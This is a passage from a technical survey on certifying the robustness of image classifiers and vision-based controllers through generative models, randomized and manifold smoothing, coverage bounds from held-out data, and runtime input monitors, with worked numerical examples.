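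Region queries let every coordinate of the code vary at once, and the method could verify few of them. Even with codes of 32 numbers, the largest $\varepsilon$ for which Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove anything was 0.01, and then only for fewer than 10% of queries. Axis queries, which vary one trained coordinate and fix all the others, did better. For many images, the classifier was provably robust over almost the whole range of that coordinate.

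Counterexamples still depend on the decoder. A code can violate the property even though the classifier labels the decoded image correctly. On the face dataset, only 34% of the violating codes gave an image that also fooled the classifier, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed codes raised these figures to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

### Learned shifts and sigmoid layers

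Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, keep the generator in front of the classifier, but give the region some thickness. They train conditional VAEs as Wong and Kolter do, one for each kind of change, and check every image in

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z \rVert \le \delta \,\}$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the centre and spread that the model predicts for the codes of changes to $x$. The radius $\delta$ is therefore in standard deviations.

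Their generators end in a sigmoid for every output value, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Toledo and colleagues had replaced the sigmoids with ReLUs, which changes the images a generator draws. Wu and colleagues keep them and approximate each one only as closely as the proof requires:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask a verifier (they use Marabou) to prove the property for this looser network. If it succeeds, the property also holds for the real one.
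3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, calculate the true sigmoid values. If they match, the counterexample is real.
4. If they don't match, give some of the wrong sigmoids a tighter bound made of two straight pieces, and return to step 2.

Suppose the input to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The curve rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and the straight line between those two ends is a valid lower bound. The verifier returns a counterexample with input 2 and output 0.75. The bound allows this because the line's height at 2 is 0.741, but the true output is 0.881. The method replaces the line with two segments, one from 0.5 up to 0.881 at input 2 and the other from there to 0.982, which excludes the false counterexample. Each two-piece bound adds an "or" to the problem, so the method starts with at most 30 of them and doubles the limit in each round.

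For one pair of networks and sheared MNIST digits, the average largest $\delta$ with a proof rose modestly, from 0.104 with straight bounds alone to 0.139 with case splits for the ReLUs and 0.157 with the refinement as well. The next table gives the number of images, out of 100 correctly classified ones, for which Wu and colleagues found a proof within 20 minutes.

| Data | Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
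|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Some of the missing proofs may be timeouts and not errors by the classifier.

These radii are small. If a code were a single number that followed the standard bell curve, $\delta = 0.5$ would include 38% of changes, and the share would be lower for codes with more numbers. In Wong and Kolter's model of CIFAR-10 damage, only a quarter of the real changes had codes within a radius of 2.7. That model covered 12 kinds of damage, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most real fog lies outside the certified sets. Each set is also centred on the model's average change, not necessarily on the original photograph.

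Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on sheared digits. At $\delta = 0.1$ they certified 86.6% of images for a classifier trained on generated shears and 62.4% for one with standard training. Two other classifiers had similar accuracy on generated images (78.7% and 79.5%) but very different certified shares (37.0% and 73.8%). Some of that difference may come from how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

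All the classifiers were smaller than common designs such as ResNet, because the underlying verifier could not handle more.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the classifier as a black box. In exchange, it gives a statistical certificate instead of a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the version that later work usually follows. It replaces the classifier $F$ with a smoothed classifier $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent answer:

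$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[F(x + \eta) = c\big]$$

The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently in every pixel. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. This works because shifting a bell curve slightly can move only a limited amount of probability across any boundary. The worst case is a flat boundary between the winning class and the rest. Moving the image a distance $s$ straight towards it lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma)$, which reaches one half exactly when $s = r$.

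Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. If we try 100 noisy copies and all of them get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, which gives $r \approx 1.5\sigma$. This is the largest radius that 100 copies can give. If fewer than 66 agree, the method abstains.

The confidence applies to each image separately, so the chance that at least one of 100 certificates is wrong may be as high as 10%. The certificate also applies to $g$, not to the original classifier, so a user has to run the network on many noisy copies of every input to benefit from it.

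Wong and Kolter also add the noise to the code of a learned perturbation set, rather than to the pixels, and so obtain a certificate for a ball of lighting changes or image damage. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does the same in the latent space of an image generator. Such certificates depend on the generator in the same way as the proofs by Wu and colleagues.

### Noise shaped like the data

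*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no generator. Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise in every direction, and almost all of that noise moves the image off the manifold. The new method also adds noise in pixel space, but shapes it to match the data around the image.

For each image, the method finds the 500 nearest neighbours in the training set by Euclidean distance and calculates their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. Principal component analysis (PCA) then gives perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the variance $\lambda_j$ of the neighbours along each $u_j$. The noise is Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2 \Sigma_x$, so it is stronger in directions where the neighbours vary more.

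The theorem behind smoothing requires equal noise in all directions. Whitening provides this by a change of coordinates that divides the distance along each $u_j$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. In the new coordinates the noise is equal in all directions, the usual formula gives a radius $r$, and the certified region is a ball. Changing back to pixels stretches the ball into an ellipsoid around the image, with semi-axes of length

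$$r\sqrt{\lambda_j}$$

For example, a two-pixel image $(0.6, 0.3)$ might have neighbours that differ mainly in overall brightness. Their variance is 0.04 along the direction $(1, 1)$, where both pixels brighten together, and 0.0004 along $(1, -1)$, where one brightens and the other darkens. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and all 100 copies get the same label, $r = 0.75$. The semi-axes are then $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$ for brightness and $0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.015$ for contrast.

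The image $(0.7, 0.4)$ is brighter by 0.1 in both pixels, a distance of 0.141. In whitened coordinates this is $0.141/0.2 = 0.71$, so the image is inside the ellipsoid. The image $(0.55, 0.35)$ is only half as far away, at 0.071, but it differs in contrast. Its whitened distance is $0.071/0.02 = 3.5$, so it is well outside.

### How much of the gain comes from smaller noise

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. Niazi and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 100 test images, counting an image only if the smoothed classifier labelled it correctly and certified it. At $\sigma = 0.10$, manifold smoothing scored 92% and ordinary smoothing 72%. At $\sigma = 0.50$, manifold smoothing still scored 92%, while ordinary smoothing fell to 45%.

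The 45% overstates how well the ordinary smoothed classifier works. With so much noise, it predicts "no smile" for practically every face and certifies that prediction, so it scores 45% only because some faces are not smiling. This is the constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues warn about.

But at the same $\sigma$, the two methods add different amounts of noise. Ordinary smoothing changes all 150,528 numbers in each image, and at $\sigma = 0.10$ its noise has a typical length of 38.8, compared with 6.1 for manifold smoothing. In an appendix, Niazi and colleagues add two fairer comparisons. Both use noise of the same typical length as manifold smoothing, and one also restricts the noise to the same PCA directions, with an equal amount in each.

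| $\sigma$ | Ordinary smoothing | Equal length, all directions | Equal length, PCA directions | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

(Manifold smoothing scores 91% at 0.50 here and 92% in the main results.)

At 0.10, the whole 20-point advantage comes from using less noise. At 0.50, the smaller noise accounts for 35 of the 46 points, the choice of directions for nine, and the shaping within those directions for two, which correspond to two images. The choice of directions matters most only at 1.00. Niazi and colleagues also report large gaps in other tasks, such as dividing a face into its parts, but those comparisons also use equal $\sigma$, so they have the same problem.

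Manifold smoothing can certify larger changes than ordinary smoothing along the directions it covers, an advantage that certified accuracy does not measure. Manifold noise spreads over at most 500 directions, while ordinary noise of equal length spreads over 150,528. If all copies agree, the ellipsoid's semi-axes are on average about $\sqrt{150{,}528/500} \approx 17$ times as long as the radius of the ordinary ball. However, the ball also covers all the directions that the ellipsoid leaves out.

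### What the ellipsoid contains

The noisy copies that Niazi and colleagues print show faces with altered smiles, open or closed mouths and different hair, but the certificate does not cover changes this large. In whitened coordinates with 500 directions, a typical noisy copy is $\sqrt{500}\,\sigma \approx 22\sigma$ from the original, while the certified radius is at most $1.5\sigma$. Even if the classifier gave 100,000 copies the same label, the limit would rise only to $3.8\sigma$.

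For the same reason, the ellipsoid contains none of the 500 neighbouring real faces unless one is nearly a copy of the original. Whitening scales their variance to 1 in each direction, so their typical distance from the image is at least about 22, while the average certified radius at $\sigma = 1$ was 1.16. The ellipsoid is also flat in about 150,000 directions, so camera noise alone would put a second photograph of the same person outside it. The certificate covers small steps in realistic directions, much like the thin lines that Hanspal and Lomuscio verify.

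The method also does not ensure that a change preserves the correct label. It chooses neighbours by distance, whether or not they are smiling, so one of the longer axes may represent how much a face smiles. A certificate that the answer stays "smile" along that axis could guarantee that the classifier gives the wrong answer for faces that are no longer smiling.

The certificate also holds the covariance fixed at the starting image. Let $g_x$ be the smoothed classifier with noise shaped by the neighbours of $x$. For every $z$ in the ellipsoid, the certificate guarantees that

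$$g_x(z) = g_x(x)$$

But if $z$ arrives as a new input, the method finds the neighbours of $z$ and shapes the noise to them, so the user gets $g_z(z)$, which the certificate does not cover. Niazi and colleagues state that the noise stays fixed and cite earlier work showing that noise that varies with the input can make certificates unsound unless it varies slowly. An engineer could use the noise of $x$ for all inputs near $x$, but would then need a rule for matching each new input to a stored image.

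The method chooses neighbours by Euclidean distance between pixels, which works better for CelebA than for most photographs because its faces are all in roughly the same position. Niazi and colleagues say that images in which objects can appear anywhere in the frame need further research. In a dataset of such images, a photograph's nearest neighbours may have a similar background but show a different object, and the PCA directions would then describe changes that the object in the photograph could never undergo.

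## Whether a proof about generated inputs holds for real ones

A verifier that uses a generator proves a property of the images the generator can produce, but the user cares about the images a camera will take. For example, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Their generator takes the same four inputs as the one in the LinearizeNN benchmark, including two latent variables. They proved that the network keeps the aircraft on the runway from a wide range of starting positions and brings it close to the centre within 16 seconds. They note that these guarantees cover only the images their generator can produce.

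It is still an open question whether a proof about generated inputs holds for real ones. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still has no formal link between its generators and a camera.

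A verifier can answer every query about generated pictures that barely resemble the road. In one emergency-braking benchmark, a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The possible distances and speeds were divided into 10,000 cells, and the verifier settled all of them in 1,043 GPU-hours, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in the other 3,464. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells unresolved. But these results are for a GAN whose four latent variables could vary only between -0.01 and 0.01. When Akinwande and colleagues compared its pictures with frames from a driving simulator, the structural similarity was 0.449, where 1 is a perfect match. The pictures had about the right average brightness but lost the structure of the scene.

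### How generated images differ from camera images

Generators lose detail, but a better design can recover some of it. Akinwande and colleagues built a decoder, which they call a world model, that takes the car's distance from the obstacle and the height of the sun as inputs instead of random numbers. On colour frames, it reached a similarity of 0.823 with about 29,000 weights, while a GAN with 3.86 million weights reached 0.489.

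A generator may also never produce some kinds of image. Katz and colleagues had to replace their first generator with a simpler one that their verifier could handle. One version of the simpler generator, trained as a GAN, produced only images of the runway between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it would have covered no image with a dash. They got better results by training the simpler generator to copy the first one's images. People who inspect generated images, as in Fijalkow and Gupta's human check and in *RBT4DNN* (2025), can spot a bad image, but they can't easily notice that a kind of image never appears.

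Generators also produce images that no camera would take. Katz and colleagues found artefacts at the edge of the latent range and cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, attribute the problem to the latent variables, because nobody knows which range of values matches the variation in real camera images. They removed these variables, so their generator produces exactly one image for each physical state. On four control tasks, this removal and a change in training made the verifier's bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But a generator with only one image per state can't represent changes in lighting, such as the same road at noon and at dusk.

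A generator and a network under test can have the same blind spots if they share a training set. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, both were trained on the same simulated frames, all from one town. If those frames contain no rain, the network may misread a wet road, and the generator will never produce an image of one that would expose the error. The overlap is even closer in the cGAN benchmark of Ladner and colleagues, where the network under test is the generator's own discriminator.

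A generator can even learn the quirks of the network under test. Geng, Li and colleagues penalise their generator when the controller responds differently to a generated image than to the real one. In a task where a car must climb a hill, this cut the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018. The aim is sensible because only the controller uses the images. But when they made the penalty 1,000 times stronger, the image error grew about fivefold while the action error hardly changed. They conclude that the generator then fits the controller and not the camera, so its images would be a poor basis for checking a different controller.

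### A bridge from generated to real inputs

A proof can still reach real inputs if they are close enough to generated ones. Let $Z$ be the set of latent codes that the verifier checks, and let $y(z)$ be the correct label of the generated input $D(z)$. The argument needs two conditions:

- Every real input lies within a distance $t$ of some generated input with the same correct label.
- The classifier gives the correct label to everything within $t$ of every generated input:

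$$\text{for all } z \in Z \text{ and all } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le t:\quad F(D(z) + \delta) = y(z)$$

The first condition implies that any real input $x$ equals $D(z) + \delta$ for some such $z$ and $\delta$, and that $y(z)$ is also the correct label of $x$. The second condition implies that the classifier gives $x$ that label.

In the two-pixel example, the decoder generates images whose first pixel is brighter than the second by 0.3, and the classifier outputs "class 1" when the first pixel is brighter. If each pixel can change by up to $t$, the difference can shrink by up to $2t$, so the second condition holds for any $t$ below 0.15. The proof then covers a camera image such as $(0.50, 0.45)$. The decoder can't generate this image, but each of its pixels differs by only 0.125 from the generated image $(0.625, 0.325)$.

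The second condition takes a lot of computation to prove. The vector $\delta$ has one number per pixel, so every pixel is an input to the query again, which removes most of the benefit of a short code.

The first condition is a statement about all real inputs, which no finite dataset can establish, but one can measure the distance from each available image to the nearest generated one. If the code $E(x)$ lies in $Z$, the reconstruction error $\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert$ is an upper limit on that distance. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image their generator could produce for each of 10,000 photographs from a flight simulator. They call the share of photographs within a chosen distance the generator's recall. The photographs were the generator's training images, so new ones may be further away. Their proof did not cover generated images with added pixel noise, which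 they left to future work.

### Measured errors and provable radii

This argument extends a proof from generated inputs to real ones only if $t$ is no larger than the radius a verifier can prove. Akinwande and colleagues report the root mean square error (RMSE) of several generators on test frames, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The RMSE is a lower bound on the L-infinity distance, which is the largest error in any single pixel. Multiplying the RMSE by the square root of the number of values in an image gives the typical Euclidean distance.

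| Task | Generator | Values per image | RMSE | Typical Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on a runway | Simplified GAN | 128 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
| Aircraft on a runway | Largest world model | 128 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 1,024 | 0.186 | 6.0 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 1,024 | 0.167 | 5.3 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,072 | 0.191 | 10.6 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 3,072 | 0.118 | 6.5 |

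(The simplified GAN's figure may be flattering, because it learned from a generator that had already seen the test frames.)

The colour braking frames have as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs, so the generator's errors can be compared with radii certified for CIFAR-10. The larger of the two usual L-infinity radii is 8/255, or about 0.031, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still uses it for a new training method. The best colour generator's RMSE is nearly four times as large. In the Euclidean norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies CIFAR-10 classifiers up to a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, and the generator's typical distance is about 15 times that. *LipNeXt* also scales its method to networks with over a billion weights and certifies a radius of 1 on ImageNet, which is an RMSE of 0.0026 for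 an image of 224 by 224 colour pixels.

These are different tasks, so the ratios are only a rough guide. A different setting of the generator might also produce an image closer to the real one, although an image generated for the wrong distance would have the wrong label. But typical errors understate the problem, because $t$ has to cover even the real image with the largest error.

The runway is a more hopeful case, since the best model's typical errors there are close to the certified radii. On MNIST, a single stroke that is one pixel out of place causes an error greater than 0.3, the largest radius Melis and colleagues use for that dataset.

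More training can't always reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Sharp Reconstruction Bounds for Autoencoders Using the Same Forward Map* (Medina and Lam, 2026) proves a lower limit on this error for one type of autoencoder. On a laser scan of a forest, the limit was 0.155 on average and the measured error was 0.185. Adding one hidden coordinate reduced the error to less than 0.000006, so in that case the code had been too short.

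It may be easier to compare the network's outputs than the images. Suppose the braking command for a real image never differs by more than $\eta$ from the command for the generated image of the same state. If the verifier proves that the command is at least $b + \eta$ for every generated image, then the command is at least $b$ for every real one. In the braking task of Geng, Li and colleagues, commands ranged from 0 to 1, and the average difference was 0.025 for their generator and 0.123 for a GAN. These averages can't serve as $\eta$, which has to be an upper limit on the difference for every image.

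### Bounding an autoencoder's worst error

A solver can sometimes prove such a limit for an autoencoder. Böing, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, define the worst-case error over a region $A$ as

$$\sup_{x \in A}\ \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert_\infty$$

If $A$ contained every real input, this number could serve as $t$. To compute it, they describe the autoencoder and the region to the SMT solver Z3, which checks whether any input in the region has an error above $\varepsilon$. They double $\varepsilon$ until Z3 proves that no such input exists, then repeatedly halve the remaining interval.

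Their smallest example has two inputs between -1 and 1, one hidden neuron $h = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and the outputs $2h$ and $-2h$. The search starts at $\varepsilon = 1$. Z3 finds an input with an error above $\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, but not for $\varepsilon = 4$. Repeatedly halving the interval between 2 and 4 then converges on 3, which is the error at the worst input, $(1, -1)$. The network maps that input to $(4, -4)$.

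They also tested an autoencoder with five hidden neurons on real heartbeat recordings, cut into windows of 35 measurements. For two types of heartbeat, they chose a typical signal and allowed each measurement to differ from it by up to 0.25. The worst-case error in these regions was between 0.77 and 1.45, depending on the window. That is a poor result, because an autoencoder that returned the typical signal for every input would have an error of at most 0.25.

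Random sampling can't replace the solver. The largest errors that Böing and colleagues found by sampling were only 60% to 87% as large as those that Z3 found, and sampling gives no upper limit on the error.

Z3 is not designed for neural networks, and Böing and colleagues say that it can't handle even MNIST. The bound also applies only to inputs inside the chosen region. In another experiment, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to sine waves and used a box of width 0.2 around each curve, which they describe as containing most of the training data. Even if the box extends 0.2 in each direction, it contains about 95% of single measurements but only $0.9545^{35} \approx 20\%$ of complete windows.

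Later methods handle larger networks but cover only small regions. Pal and Johnson's *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) bounds an autoencoder's output for signals of 100 measurements when one measurement is faulty. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) reports bounds for a VAE on full-sized MNIST digits, with each query taking up to seven hours. A VAE draws its codes at random, so *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) gives an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, again only for inputs close to a given one.

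### Estimating coverage from held-out inputs

A sample can't prove that every real input is in the verified set, but it can limit the share that isn't. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of inputs falls outside. The probability that $n$ independent inputs all fall inside is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$ this is about 5%, and for larger $p$ it is smaller. So if 3,000 held-out inputs all fall inside, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of that distribution falls outside. In general, when all $n$ inputs fall inside, the limit is about $3/n$. If one of the 3,000 falls outside, the limit rises to about 0.16%, and if ten do, it rises to about 0.57%.

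The test requires a verified set that can contain real images, such as all inputs within distance $t$ of a generated image, the inputs that a reconstruction filter accepts, or a density level set.

The inputs must be independent, which video frames are not. The colour braking benchmark has 2,487 test frames from only 50 simulated drives. If every frame fell inside a verified set, treating the frames as independent would give an upper limit of 0.12% on the share of frames outside it. If we count drives instead, we can conclude only that at most 5.8% of drives contain a frame outside the set.

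The verified set must also be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out inputs, because the calculation no longer applies if we choose $t$ to just cover all 3,000. We can instead choose $t$ from data with conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) describes. We measure the distances of 999 inputs from the generated set and let $t$ be the largest. If the next input comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the largest distance, so the new one lies within $t$ with a probability of at least 99.9%. This probability is an average over all the samples we might have drawn, which is a weaker guarantee than the 95% confidence limit. The verifier must still prove the property for that $t$.

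A limit of 0.1% may also be too weak. The braking system receives 20 images a second, so at that rate one image every 50 seconds would be outside the proof. To lower the limit to one in a million, we would need about three million independent inputs.

A more basic objection is that, if we have 3,000 labelled inputs, we can just run the classifier on them. If it labels them all correctly, the same formula gives 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 0.1%, without a verifier or a generator. The proof adds a guarantee for every input in the verified set, including any that an attacker might choose from it. This guarantee still holds when the mix of inputs changes, whereas the error rate from a test applies only to the mix tested.

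### Changes after deployment

The coverage limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. If the held-out images all show dry roads, 3,000 successes provide no evidence of coverage for snowy roads. The proof remains valid for images in the verified set, but any number of new images may fall outside it.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a change of surroundings weakens a guarantee. It models a camera system's errors with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. For example, if the original data suggest that the system misjudges its position in 2% to 4% of images, a program called a model checker calculates the highest probability of an accident across that range.

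Before using the system somewhere new, the engineer collects data there and calculates the probability that the new error rate is within the range. With 30 errors in 1,000 images and no prior preference for any rate, this probability is about 93%, so the old guarantee probably still holds. With 60 errors it is well below 1%, and the engineer should not rely on the guarantee. In experiments on an artificial task and a simulated car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. But it uses only data collected before deployment, so it can't detect later changes, such as a lens getting dirty.

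### Proving a property and monitoring its assumption

A runtime monitor, a program that checks each input during use, can detect some of these changes. In assume-guarantee verification, the verifier proves that the network is safe for all inputs that meet an assumption, and the monitor raises a warning whenever an input doesn't meet it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this to an Audi network that receives a camera image and suggests the next point the car should drive to. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. No formula describes a right-hand bend in terms of pixels, and the network was too large to verify as a whole.

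They therefore split it, as Hanspal and Lomuscio later did, into first layers $\varphi$ that compute features and last layers $T$ that use them. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training images through $\varphi$ and record the smallest and largest value of each feature. These ranges define a set $S$.
2. Train a small network $h$ that receives the features and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right.
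3. Prove that for every list of features $v$ in $S$ with $h(v) = 1$, the suggestion $T(v)$ is not far to the left.
4. During use, check whether $\varphi(x)$ is in $S$ for each new image $x$, and raise a warning if it isn't.

The verifier needs no generator and analyzes only the last few layers. If the monitor raises no warning and $h$ outputs 1, the proof applies to the camera image itself.

Separate ranges for each feature were often too loose for a proof because they ignore how the features vary together. Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring features. With data from one stretch of a German motorway, they proved that in a right-hand bend the network never suggests steering far left, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on. They suspect a flaw in the network itself.

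### What a monitor misses

The proof covers all of $S$, so an unfamiliar image whose features fall inside $S$ does not undermine it. However, $h$ can misjudge such an image. If the first layers turn a right-hand bend into the features of a straight road, $h$ outputs 0, and the monitor raises no alarm because those features are normal. The proof then places no limit on the suggestion. An attacker willing to leave the data manifold could search for such an image.

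Cheng and colleagues use $\gamma$ for the probability that an image shows the condition but $h$ misses it. They conclude that the guarantee holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided the network was also safe on any training images that $h$ missed. That probability can overstate the guarantee for images of bends. If 5% of images show a right-hand bend and $h$ misses one bend in ten, $\gamma$ is only 0.5%, but the proof leaves out 10% of the bends.

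Some conditions can't be monitored this way. When Cheng and colleagues trained $h$ to detect traffic in the next lane, its accuracy was little better than chance. The last layers had probably discarded that information because it wasn't needed to choose the next point.

A monitor can also reject too many normal images. Che, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Verifier Networks*, built one from a conditional VAE, which estimates how probable an image is given the label the classifier chose. Despite its name, the method gives no proof about the classifier. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass. The other 5% are false alarms, an average of one per second at 20 images a second. The same threshold let through 3.6% of house-number photographs when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has no house numbers. A stricter threshold would let fewer through but reject more normal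 images.

The 5% of images that the monitor rejects are those to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and they may include real but rare events such as an overturned lorry or a child in a carnival costume. If such events make up one image in 1,000, the monitor can reject every one of them and still pass 95% of normal images. A coverage limit of 0.1% has the same weakness, since the missing 0.1% may consist entirely of emergencies. Adding rare images to the data that define $S$ would reduce the rejections, but it would also enlarge $S$, and the proof might then fail.

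Cheng and colleagues point out that a warning can reveal gaps in the training data, so engineers can collect the rejected images and use them later. While the car is moving, however, something else has to take over. The Audi network was designed as a standby for a conventional perception system, so if it is in use because that system has failed, there may be no other backup.
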